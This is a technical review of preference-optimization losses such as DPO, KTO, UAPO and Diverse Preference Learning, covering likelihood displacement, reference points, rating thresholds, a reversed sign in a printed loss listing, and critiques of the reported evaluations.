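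A preference label shows which of two responses is better, but not whether either is good. If both are bad, most of the probability should go to some third response that nobody labelled, whereas if both are good, much of it can stay where it is. This missing information would do no harm if we knew the relative rewards of all possible responses, but a labelled pair covers only two. The best policy under the KL penalty weights each response by exp( r(x, y)/β ) and divides by Z(x). Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies both by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change. If it has to answer every prompt, it should favour the better response however bad both are.

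Shifting all rewards by the same amount does matter once responses have values measured from a fixed point. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that two reward functions can predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, yet assign different values to the responses. For example, if the value is σ(r), rewards of 1 and 0 have values of 0.73 and 0.50. Subtracting 2 from both rewards lowers the values to 0.27 and 0.12.

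### When both responses become less likely

Since only the log-likelihood gap matters to the DPO loss, training can reduce the loss while both responses become less likely. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run in which DPO trained GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. The log-probabilities, averaged over the pairs, were:

| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
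|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap grew elevenfold, while the typical chosen response became more than 10²⁶ times less likely. The size of this fall is not typical, because a thousand passes over 100 pairs is far more than normal training. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other does not show that the model generates better responses.

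Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement: the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even as the loss falls. It can be harmless, and sometimes it is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO must lower the likelihood of chosen responses if supervised fine-tuning has matched the reference model to their distribution. The average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over those responses is then the negative of a KL divergence, which cannot be above zero, so any move away from the reference model lowers the average.

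When the preferred response loses probability, it matters which responses gain it. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability.

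In their explanation, a model represents the text so far as a vector and each possible next token as another vector, and a token's score is the inner product of the two. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose that "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.5, 1). The direction is then (0.5, −1), and adding it to the text's vector changes the score of "Never" by −1.75, of "No" by −0.5 and of "Yes" by +0.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened by 1.25, as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained the most. This happens because subtracting two similar vectors removes most of what they share, including the part that meant "no".

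For longer responses, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal vectors to score how similar the two responses in a pair were. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each set with a different level of similarity. The chosen responses' log-probability fell more when the pairs were more similar, and it rose on the least similar pairs. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also links displacement to similar pairs.

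Interference between pairs may add to displacement. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one update on a single pair raised the chosen response's likelihood. With many pairs in the training data, updates for one pair also changed the likelihoods of related responses in other pairs, which could lower the likelihood of a chosen response. The one-prompt experiments show that displacement can occur without this interference, but Razin and colleagues' theory allows for extra pairs making it worse.

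Their most consequential experiment was on refusals. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench test set, they sampled two responses from the model to be trained and labeled a refusal as preferred over an answer. If both were refusals or both were answers, a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO, which was meant to make the models refuse more often, lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

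For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. By the standard of the experiment, the rejected response in these pairs was also good, as in the pair rated 9 and 8, and making it less likely made refusals less likely in general. Training only on pairs of the same type, whether two refusals or two harmful answers, also lowered the refusal rate.

### Why the KL penalty does not prevent this

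DPO's loss comes from an objective that penalises drift from a reference model, so the fall needs explaining. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace it to the form of the penalty. Let t be the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. The KL divergence is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × t log t over all responses. The function t log t is 0 at t = 1 but is lowest at t = 1/e ≈ 0.37, where it is negative. The sum over all responses still cannot fall below zero, because probability that leaves one response has to go to another.

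Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the labelled responses, so the policy can move probability to unlabelled ones without being penalised. The best policy under this penalty gives every labelled response, chosen or rejected, at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some unlabelled response has at least as high a reward. That condition is easy to meet because only two of the countless possible responses are labelled. The result shows that the loss allows such a policy, not that training will reach it.

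Their remedy replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. In the resulting loss, β is divided by t, so the effective penalty grows as a response's probability falls. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR with this loss and report competitive performance and less displacement than with DPO. Since t is the response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, a reference-free method would need something else to compare the response's probability with.

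### A reference point in KTO

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) replaces pairs with single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. It takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to some reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the reward of a response as r = log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) and its value as

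v = λ_D σ( β(r − z₀) ) if the response is desirable,

v = λ_U σ( β(z₀ − r) ) if it is undesirable.

The weights λ_D and λ_U are 1 by default, and the loss for a response is its weight minus its value. The reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model.

The word "reference" has three meanings here. KTO's reference point is a number. The reference model is the frozen network whose probabilities appear in r. A reference answer is a text that a judge sees alongside the response it scores. Standard KTO needs a reference point and a reference model, but no reference answer.

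Computing z₀ exactly would mean sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They avoid the matched responses because people often picked those for being especially good or bad, so their rewards are extreme. All examples in the batch share the resulting estimate, which is biased but quick to compute.

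A reward counts as a gain when it exceeds the reference point, z₀. If training raises r for a desirable response through a blunt change that also increases the divergence, z₀ rises too and the value hardly improves. No gradient passes through z₀, so training does not optimize it directly. However, z₀ affects the size of the updates, which are largest for responses with rewards near z₀ and get smaller as rewards move away from it in either direction. Removing z₀ lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

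The pair in the DPO example has rewards of 2 and −1. With β = 0.1 and z₀ = 1, the KTO loss is 0.475 for the chosen response, labelled desirable, and 0.450 for the rejected one, labelled undesirable, or 0.925 in total. If both log-probabilities fall by 20 while z₀ stays the same, the DPO loss does not change, but the KTO total rises to 0.970 because the chosen response's loss grows by more than the rejected one's shrinks. This gives limited protection against both log-probabilities falling, since the gradient raising the chosen response's log-probability is now less than half as strong. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the rewards of desirable and undesirable responses both decline when the learning rate is too high.

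KTO can use absolute labels but does not produce them. To train on preference datasets, Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled every chosen response desirable and every rejected one undesirable, an assumption they call naive. The rejected response rated 8 then counts as undesirable, and the chosen response rated 3 counts as desirable. The reference point cannot correct this because it measures how far the policy has moved, not response quality.

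KTO also has a reference-free version, which assumes a uniform reference model, so r − z₀ becomes log π(y | x) + H(π), where H(π) is the policy's entropy. (Ethayarajh and colleagues print a minus sign before the entropy, but the algebra gives a plus.) Since H(π) is the average of −log π over the policy's own responses, this sum is positive when a response is more likely than the policy's typical output. With λ_D raised to 1.75, this version scored 47.5 on GSM8K, against 53.5 for standard KTO, and 51.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, against 52.6. Changing λ_D to 1.5 or 2.0 lowered performance by several more points.

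### A learned anchor in UAPO

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, let the model learn the dividing line. Their method, UAPO, adds a dummy response to each prompt and trains the chosen response to score above it and the rejected one to score below it:

L_UAPO = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − u(x) ) − log σ( u(x) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where u(x) is the dummy's score, or anchor. This loss is never smaller than the ordinary pairwise loss for the same rewards. It works with any implicit reward. The SimPO version, SimUAPO, keeps SimPO's length-normalised reward and sets the anchor to

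u(x) = (β/n) Σ log σ( w·hᵢ + b ) + k.

Here hᵢ is the model's last internal vector for the i-th of the prompt's n tokens, w and b are learned, and k is a constant. Wang and colleagues write the anchor as the score of a response, but they compute it from the prompt alone, and no text corresponds to it.

They argue that the anchor has to vary by prompt, and give two examples from a trained model. On a request to remove non-primes from a list, the chosen response scored −9.9, the anchor −10.8 and the rejected response −11.6. On a request to explain all machine learning algorithms with code, the same three scores were −11.3, −19.9 and −21.7. A fixed anchor of −10.8 would have counted the second prompt's chosen response as bad.

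But an anchor that moves freely with the prompt does not fix an absolute level. For a single pair, the loss is smallest when u(x) is halfway between the two rewards. It then equals −2 log σ( (r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))/2 ), which again depends only on the difference. The SimPO rewards in the earlier example were −4 and −3, so the best anchor is −3.5 and the loss is 1.95. If both rewards fall by 2 and the anchor falls with them, the loss is still 1.95, but if the anchor stays at −3.5, the loss rises to 2.78. Because all prompts share w and b, the anchor cannot follow every pair exactly, which may partly hold it in place. In Wang and colleagues' training curves, however, the chosen responses' reward still fell, though more slowly than that of the rejected ones, with the anchor between them.

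The gains on ordinary pairs are small. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent:

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.5 | 41.2 | 68.8 |
| UAPO | 23.1 | 41.2 | 70.2 |
| SimPO | 29.0 | 50.1 | 72.6 |
| SimUAPO | 28.6 | 51.2 | 73.5 |

When Wang and colleagues evaluated the Mistral models three times, SimPO and SimUAPO both averaged 28.9%.

Each term of the loss contains only one labelled response, so UAPO can also use unpaired responses. Wang and colleagues tested this with one winning and three losing responses per prompt. On Llama-3-8B, SimUAPO's rate rose from 51.2% to 55.2%, while SimPO's fell from 50.1% to 45.7%. On Mistral-7B, SimUAPO's length-controlled rate fell from 28.6% to 21.9% even though its uncorrected rate rose from 32.2% to 40.5%, which suggests that its answers got longer. A reward model had picked the best of five responses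 to each prompt as the winner, so the "winning" label still showed only that a response was better than the alternatives.

The constant k had a larger effect than the choice between SimPO and SimUAPO. Without it, SimUAPO's rate on Gemma-2-9B dropped from 73.5% to 60.8%. A large k probably starts the anchor well above both rewards. The first term then raises the chosen response at nearly full strength and the second barely affects the rejected one, so early training resembles supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also found that SimUAPO worked with k anywhere from 5 to 20, whereas SimPO collapsed when its margin m was 10 or more. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because a larger m requires a wider gap between the responses, while k only moves the anchor.

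### Thresholds on ratings

The most direct solution is to collect ratings and draw a line on the scale. Nath and colleagues do this with two thresholds, which separate accepted, partially accepted and rejected responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest something similar for KTO: label responses above a threshold desirable and those below it undesirable, and give extreme scores more weight. The line has to be the same for all prompts. REFA's cut-off, the average score for the prompt, would still count the response rated 3 as a good one. With a fixed threshold of 5, the methods treat the two pairs as follows:

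| Method | Rated 9 and 8 | Rated 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO or SimPO | 9 beats 8 | 3 beats 2 |
| KTO, labels from pairs | 9 desirable, 8 undesirable | 3 desirable, 2 undesirable |
| UAPO | 9 above the anchor, 8 below | 3 above the anchor, 2 below |
| KTO, labels from the threshold | both desirable | both undesirable |

Only the threshold distinguishes the two prompts, because the ratings it uses already contain the information needed to do so. But its labels also depend on how strict each rater is, since a strict rater's 5 may be a lenient rater's 7. Two responses of nearly equal quality get opposite labels if their ratings fall just either side of the threshold. A single threshold may also be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others, since people tolerate looseness in a poem that they would not accept in a factual answer.

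### When every response is bad

If every available response to a prompt is bad, a comparison still produces a winner. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject all the responses, an idea from economic models of consumer choice known as the outside option. They set the reward of rejecting everything to zero, so the probability of picking response i is

exp R(x, yᵢ) / ( 1 + Σ exp R(x, yⱼ) ),

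where the sum runs over the responses on offer. Two responses with rewards of 2 and 1 lead to a rejection 9% of the time. With rewards of −2 and −3, the figure is 84%. Annotators who do pick one choose the better response 73% of the time in both cases, so a dataset without the outside option would look the same. With it, adding a constant to every reward changes the predictions, and a positive reward means that the response is acceptable for that prompt. Rho and Lee note that an existing dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, but its creators used the label only to discard those pairs.

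They tested the idea on film reviews. A small Gemma model wrote the continuations, and a sentiment classifier simulated the annotator, accepting any continuation it rated positive. The system generated N candidates and kept the one the trained reward model scored highest. As N rose from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of unacceptable outputs that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 to 210 on 1,000 prompts. When all the candidates are bad, a larger pool is more likely to contain one that the reward model scores too highly. Raising the acceptance threshold with the number of candidates, and generating them in two batches of 16, cut these errors to 63, while average quality fell from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. So even a reward model with a meaningful zero needs a safety margin when it is used to pick the best of many candidates. The result comes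 from a simulated annotator with a very simple standard, and human judgements of acceptability would be less clear-cut.

Training a policy on such a prompt is harder than filtering its outputs. The fine-tuning terms in CPO and ORPO keep the chosen response from becoming less likely, but here they teach the model to imitate a response rated 3. If both responses are labeled undesirable, KTO makes both less likely but doesn't determine which responses become more likely, and those could be worse. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments suggest that the data must also include a good response. Adding a fine-tuning term prevented the drop in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate more. When the same unsafe prompts were paired with responses from a variety of models, labeled by human raters, DPO made the chosen responses more likely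 and the refusal rate did not collapse.

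## Diverse Preference Learning, a loss with three weighted parts

Nath and colleagues' Diverse Preference Learning (DPL) combines three existing training signals in one reference-free loss: fine-tuning on the chosen response, a contrast between the two responses, and a penalty on the likelihood of the rejected one. DPL uses ratings to weight the signals for each pair, because a pairwise label doesn't show whether both responses were good or both were bad. It only fine-tunes on the better response when both are good, and only penalises the worse one when both are bad.

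### The three terms

For one labelled pair, the loss is

L_DPL = −α log π(y⁺ | x) − γ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) − η log( 1 − π(y⁻ | x) ).

The first term, weighted by α, is the SFT loss on the chosen response. The second, weighted by γ, is the Bradley–Terry loss with an implicit reward r. The third, weighted by η, gets smaller as the rejected response becomes less likely. Each category of preference pairs has its own set of the three weights.

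DPL has two variants, which differ only in the implicit reward. DPL-O uses log odds, as ORPO does:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / (1 − π(y | x)) ).

DPL-N uses SimPO's length-normalised reward without the target margin:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) log π(y | x).

Nath and colleagues set β to 1 in both. They expect the fine-tuning term to keep the policy from overfitting to bad responses, and the penalty to keep it from overfitting to good ones. Each of these two terms contains only one response, so DPL could also learn from unpaired good or bad responses. The experiments used only pairs, so they did not test this.

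When all three weights are positive, the best gap between the chosen and rejected responses is still infinite, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found for DPO. Every term in the loss is smallest when the chosen response has probability 1 and the rejected one has probability 0. The penalty pushes in the same direction as the contrast, so it cannot limit the gap. DPL protects against this by setting γ to zero for many pairs.

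### From scores to weights

On UltraFeedback, Nath and colleagues split GPT-4's ten-point scale at 7 and 4. They call scores of 7 or more "accepted", scores from 4 up to 7 "partially accepted", and scores below 4 "rejected". That last name is unfortunate, because the rejected response in a pair is simply the lower-scoring one and may have scored 8. Here the three bands are called high, middle and low. The bands of the two responses determine the weights:

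| Example scores | Chosen | Rejected | α | γ | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 3 | high | low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 and 8 | high | high | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 and 5 | high | middle | 1 | ¾ | 0 |
| 6 and 5 | middle | middle | ¾ | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 3 | middle | low | ¾ | ¾ | 1 |
| 3 and 2 | low | low | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the pair scored 9 and 3, all three parts of the loss have full weight: the policy learns to imitate the response scored 9, prefer it to the one scored 3, and make the one scored 3 less likely. For the pair scored 8 and 5, the contrast has less weight and the penalty has none, since a response scored 5 is not bad enough to suppress outright. For the pair scored 6 and 3, the penalty has full weight, but imitation of the response scored 6 has three quarters of its usual weight.

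DPL applies no contrast to the pair scored 9 and 8. It fine-tunes on the 9 and ignores the 8, so the preference affects only which response the policy imitates. This avoids a problem that Razin and colleagues found with DPO, where training on pairs where both responses were refusals made refusals less likely in general. If a judge scored both refusals 7 or higher, DPL would imitate the better one and ignore the other.

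DPL uses both ratings to categorise a pair, but it does not use both responses as fully as their ratings would allow. Unlike CPO and ORPO, it does not imitate the chosen response in the pair rated 3 and 2. But it penalises only the response rated 2, although the one rated 3 falls below the same threshold. It also does not imitate the response rated 8 in the pair of good responses, which could have served as a second example.

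The thresholds also measure preference strength poorly, because the contrast depends on whether a pair straddles a threshold. Scores of 10 and 7 differ by three points but share a band, so they get no contrast. Scores of 7 and 6 differ by only one point but get a contrast of ¾, and scores of 4 and 3 get the same contrast plus the full penalty. Cui and colleagues used the score difference more directly when they trained a reward model on UltraFeedback. They rescaled it to between 0 and 1 and subtracted it inside σ, which required a larger reward gap where the scores were further apart.

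Nath and colleagues' weight table has separate rows for pairs they call nondeterministic, whose scores are almost equal. These rows have the same weights as the rows for two responses in the same band, so a pair scored 8 and 8 gets the same weights as a pair scored 9 and 8. The separate rows can matter only when nearly equal scores fall on opposite sides of a threshold, as with 7 and 6. Nath and colleagues do not state how close two scores must be to count as almost equal.

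They chose the weights partly by intuition and partly by a limited search on validation data, and they expect a fuller search would find better ones. The policy never outputs an estimate of baseline desirability, which enters only through the weights. Its effect on the model depends on what the three terms do.

### Confidence and edit distance on TL;DR

On TL;DR, Nath and colleagues replace baseline desirability with the annotators' confidence and set the two thresholds at its 66th and 33rd percentiles. For preference strength, they use the edit distance between the two summaries, with thresholds at the same percentiles. They do not explain how they use one confidence value and one edit distance per pair to assign bands to two separate responses.

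Neither substitute measures the same thing as what it replaces. Confidence reflects only how sure an annotator is about which summary is better, so if high confidence counts as "accepted", DPL will fine-tune at full weight on the better of two bad summaries whenever the annotator was sure of the choice. Annotators also use the confidence scale differently. Stiennon and colleagues set a separate high-confidence threshold for each annotator, at the level where they expected the annotator's choices to agree with their own 80% of the time. A percentile computed over the whole dataset ignores these differences.

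Edit distance measures how much the wording differs, which can have little to do with quality. To test their reward models, Stiennon and colleagues had annotators improve summaries with as few changes as possible. Other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, more agreement than annotators reached on ordinary comparisons. In another test, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, a small change that can make it false. DPL's rule could classify such pairs as weak preferences.

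### The penalty has almost no gradient

The third term can round to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. In the example pair used for the other methods, the rejected response has a log-probability of −45, so its probability is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The penalty, −log(1 − 3 × 10⁻²⁰), should also be about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, but the computer rounds 1 − 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to exactly 1, so the penalty comes out as zero.

The gradient of the penalty −log(1 − π) with respect to log π is π/(1 − π), which is again about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The fine-tuning term has a gradient of size 1 with respect to the chosen response's log-probability, so no plausible value of η would make the penalty matter. The penalty works as intended only for very short responses. If the rejected response has two tokens, each with probability 0.9, then π is 0.81 and the gradient is 4.3.

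Nath and colleagues take the penalty from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, who apply it to single tokens. Their aim was to stop language models from repeating themselves. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, 43% of the word sequences their model generated were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. At each position they add

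−Σ log( 1 − p(c | preceding text) ),

where the sum runs over a set of unwanted tokens c, such as words that have already appeared. They also have a version for whole generated passages, but it still adds up penalties on individual tokens. The probability of one token is rarely tiny, so the gradient survives. If each of the 30 tokens in the rejected response has probability e⁻¹·⁵ ≈ 0.22, the penalty is 0.25 per token and its gradient with respect to each token's log-probability is 0.29.

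Applying the penalty token by token would give DPL a working third term, but DPL would have to penalise every token in a rejected response, including the sound parts of an 80%-correct answer. A preference label does not show which words made the response worse. Welleck and colleagues, by contrast, choose which tokens to penalise and leave out the correct next token. The push on a token's score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, is proportional to the token's probability, so a word with probability 0.9 gets nine times the push of a word with probability 0.1. The penalty would therefore fall mostly on the most predictable words, which are often grammatical ones.

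DPL-O's odds have the same problem as the penalty. Without the averaging over tokens that Hong and colleagues use in ORPO, the log odds of a response practically equal its log-probability, and the reward reduces to β log π(y | x). As printed, DPL-O is therefore in effect CPO with β = 1 and weights that vary by pair. Nath and colleagues suggest that the 1 − π in the denominator partly replaces the regularising effect of a reference model, but it cannot do so because it is always about 1.

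Averaging makes a large difference for the example pair. With all three weights at 1 and β = 1, the terms are:

| Term | Whole response | Averaged over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 40 | 2.0 |
| DPL-O contrast | 0.007 | 1.04 |
| DPL-N contrast | – | 0.97 |
| Penalty | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.25 |

If DPL-O uses the probability of the whole response, it treats this pair as already well ranked and does little except fine-tune. If it averages over the response's length, all three terms contribute. Nath and colleagues describe their odds reward as a simplified form of ORPO's, which suggests that they averaged, but their equations show division by length only for DPL-N, not for DPL-O.

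If training followed the equations as printed, η would have no practical effect on responses of ordinary length. The pairs scored 9 and 3 or 6 and 3 would train the policy only through the fine-tuning and contrast terms, and the pair scored 3 and 2 would not train it at all. DPL would still avoid imitating bad responses, but it would have no effective training signal against them when both responses in a pair are bad.

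### A reversed sign in the printed code

Nath and colleagues also print a short PyTorch listing of the DPL-O loss, which differs from the equation. The listing computes the penalty as −log(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the log-probability of the rejected response, while the equation uses the probability π(y⁻ | x) instead of ℓ. The final line then subtracts the penalty from the total, so the loss contains +log(1 − ℓ).

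For the example pair, ℓ is −45 and the added term is log 46 ≈ 3.83. If the rejected response became less likely and ℓ fell to −60, the term would rise to log 61 ≈ 4.11. Training minimises the loss, so the term makes the rejected response more likely, the opposite of its purpose. The double minus sign causes this reversal, which would occur even with a probability in place of ℓ. With a probability, the term would be negligible, as in the printed equation, but the log-probability gives it a gradient of 1/46 ≈ 0.022, which is large enough to matter.

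The mistake would do the most harm when both responses are bad. With scores of 3 and 2, the penalty is the only active term, so the listing would train the policy toward the response scored 2. With scores of 9 and 3, the contrast opposes the reversed penalty. At a gap of 5 in whole-response log-probability, the contrast pushes the rejected response down with a strength of σ(−5) ≈ 0.007, less than the 0.022 with which the penalty pushes it up. The two balance at a gap of about 3.8, so the mistake would limit the gap, which the correct loss leaves unbounded.

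The listing is probably not the exact code behind the experiments. The line that computes ℓ multiplies each token's log-probability by the number of tokens, apparently because a pair of brackets is missing, and would raise an error for most batch shapes. The listing also miscalculates the log odds ratio, subtracting log(1 + p⁻ − p⁺) from the difference of log-probabilities instead of log( (1 − p⁺)/(1 − p⁻) ), where p⁺ and p⁻ are the two probabilities. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.8, it gives 0.22 instead of 0.81. DPL-O's good results are weak evidence that the reversed penalty was absent or did little harm, but anyone reimplementing the method should start from the equations and apply the penalty per token.

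Nath and colleagues make a smaller error in the appendix when they extend the infinite-gap argument to the length-normalised reward. Their equation 10 moves the division inside the logarithm, turning (log π)/|y| into log(π/|y|). Dividing a logarithm by the length is the same as taking a root of the probability, so the correct expression is log(π^(1/|y|)). For the example pair with β = 1, the correct reward difference is −0.5, while the printed formula gives 5.4, which reverses the ranking. The conclusion still holds, because an infinite gap requires the rejected response's probability to go to zero, as with SimPO.

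### How the experiments compared six models

All the experiments used Phi-3-Mini, an instruction-tuned Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Nath and colleagues compared DPL-O and DPL-N with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), ORPO, SimPO and KTO. Each DPL run took about six hours on a single A100 GPU. To fit in the GPU's memory, they kept only prompts and responses shorter than 1,024 tokens.

DPL, ORPO and SimPO were trained for 2,000 steps with 64 pairs per step and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. KTO started from the SFT model and made one pass over the data with batches of 16 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The baselines used standard or recommended settings, while Nath and colleagues searched for good DPL weights on validation data, so some of DPL's advantage may come from tuning.

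GPT-4o was the main judge. For each test prompt, it received responses from all six models in random order, along with the dataset's preferred response as a reference, and rated each from 1 to 5 for overall quality, honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and safety. The model with the highest rating won the prompt, and tied models shared the win, so each model in a three-way tie got a third of a win. An average model should therefore win about a sixth of the prompts.

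The test measures transfer from Reddit posts to news, because the models trained on TL;DR had to summarise articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. That dataset's reference summaries are a modest standard, because Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary.

A second test used AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o comparing each model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the share of wins in percent:

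| | UltraFeedback, overall | UltraFeedback, safety | TL;DR, overall | TL;DR, safety | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.4 | 12.8 | 8.8 | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| SimPO | 13.2 | 15.0 | 13.4 | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| ORPO | 13.3 | 15.1 | 12.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| KTO | 17.1 | 16.8 | 15.2 | 12.4 | 14.0 |
| DPL-N | 17.7 | 16.4 | 13.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 |
| DPL-O | 21.3 | 16.1 | 22.9 | 15.2 | 16.2 |

DPL-O won the most prompts overall on both datasets, and it also led on honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. DPL-N was barely ahead of KTO on UltraFeedback. On TL;DR, it was behind KTO and about level with SimPO.

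The columns from the six-way comparison should each add up to 100%, but the UltraFeedback columns add up to about 92% and the TL;DR columns to about 87%. Within each dataset, the total is the same for every quality GPT-4o rated, so some prompts probably had no usable verdict but still counted in the denominator. Correcting for this would raise DPL-O's overall share on UltraFeedback to about 23% and KTO's to about 19%, without changing the ranking.

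On AlpacaEval's 805 questions, each win rate has a standard error of a little over one point. DPL-O's lead of about five points over ORPO and SimPO is unlikely to be due to chance, but its two-point lead over KTO could be. Nath and colleagues report only win rates that are not adjusted for answer length, so a preference for longer answers could explain some of the differences.

### Safety

DPL-O led except on safety, where KTO won most often on UltraFeedback and ORPO won most often on TL;DR. In their abstract, Nath and colleagues describe DPL's responses as safer on average than those of existing methods. This is true relative to the average of the four baselines, but DPL did not beat the best baseline on either dataset. The differences are also small, with the four best models on UltraFeedback within two points of one another.

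The training data give little reason to expect a gain. UltraFeedback's scores do not cover safety, and as *Helpful or Safe?* points out, reducing them to one chosen response means favoring either helpfulness or safety whenever the two conflict. The same choice is built into DPL's thresholds. A harmful but thorough answer with a score of 9 would fall in the high band, and DPL would train the model to imitate it at full weight.

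### What the comparison leaves open

The example responses in the appendix suggest another possible reason for DPL-O's wins. Asked for a one-sentence text message declining another date, KTO's model wrote one, then invented a harder version of the task, answered it with a poem, and added two follow-up questions with answers. After summarizing a news article, it again added questions and answers. DPL-O's model gave six alternative messages for the first prompt, which also ignores the request for one sentence but is less strange. Nath and colleagues picked these examples from cases where DPL-O scored higher, so the examples don't show how often either model responds this way. If KTO's model often failed to stop, however, part of the gap reflects how well that training run taught it to end a response.

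It is also hard to tell which part of DPL produced the gain over ORPO. ORPO's contrast had a weight of 0.1, whereas DPL-O's had a weight of ¾ or 1 wherever it was active. Nath and colleagues did not include a run with the same weights for every pair, which would have separated the effect of a stronger contrast from that of choosing weights by score. They also did not test the loss without the penalty.

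None of the evaluations tests whether the model learned baseline desirability. GPT-4o rated every response on an absolute scale, but the results show only which model came first, so a prompt on which the best response scored 2 counts the same as one on which it scored 5. Average ratings, or the share of responses below a fixed score, would have been closer to the method's stated aim.

The experiments also did not compare DPL with DPO, even though DPL is meant to fix weaknesses that the introduction attributes to DPO. KTO was the only baseline with a reference model, and the experiments covered a single model size. No full code release or independent test of DPL seems to have appeared since.

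### Leaving out the equally rated pairs

By Nath and colleagues' count, GPT-4 rated the two responses about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. To see whether such pairs help, they trained each DPL variant again without them. An OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained as a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, then scored the responses. These are the percentages of test prompts on which it scored the DPL model's response above the baseline's:

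| | SFT | ORPO | SimPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UltraFeedback** | | | | |
| DPL-N | 69.8 | 58.7 | 51.8 | 58.8 |
| DPL-N, without equal pairs | 68.5 | 54.0 | 47.5 | 56.5 |
| DPL-O | 92.1 | 68.1 | 65.7 | 60.5 |
| DPL-O, without equal pairs | 90.8 | 66.0 | 63.8 | 59.9 |
| **TL;DR** | | | | |
| DPL-N | 75.9 | 58.9 | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| DPL-N, without equal pairs | 77.6 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.2 |
| DPL-O | 79.2 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
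| DPL-O, without equal pairs | 78.7 | 63.2 | 61.3 | 65.4 |

Leaving out the equal pairs lowered DPL-O's win rate by about 1.5 points on average and DPL-N's by about 3.7. A win rate near 65% on 1,000 prompts, the number used for TL;DR, has a standard error of 1.5 points, so DPL-O's drop in any one comparison could be chance. A small real effect is more plausible because the drop appears in all eight of its comparisons, though all the comparisons on a given dataset use the same two trained models. DPL-N's larger drops are more convincing, except against SFT on TL;DR.

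Nath and colleagues take the result as evidence that DPL captures weak preferences, but the weights suggest a simpler explanation. When two responses share a high score, DPL fine-tunes on one of them and sets the weights on the other two parts of the loss to zero, so the model learns to imitate that response but learns no preference between the two. Leaving such pairs out therefore removes some good examples from the data. To show that DPL's treatment of weak preferences matters, one would have to keep the pairs and train on them with the usual contrast between responses.

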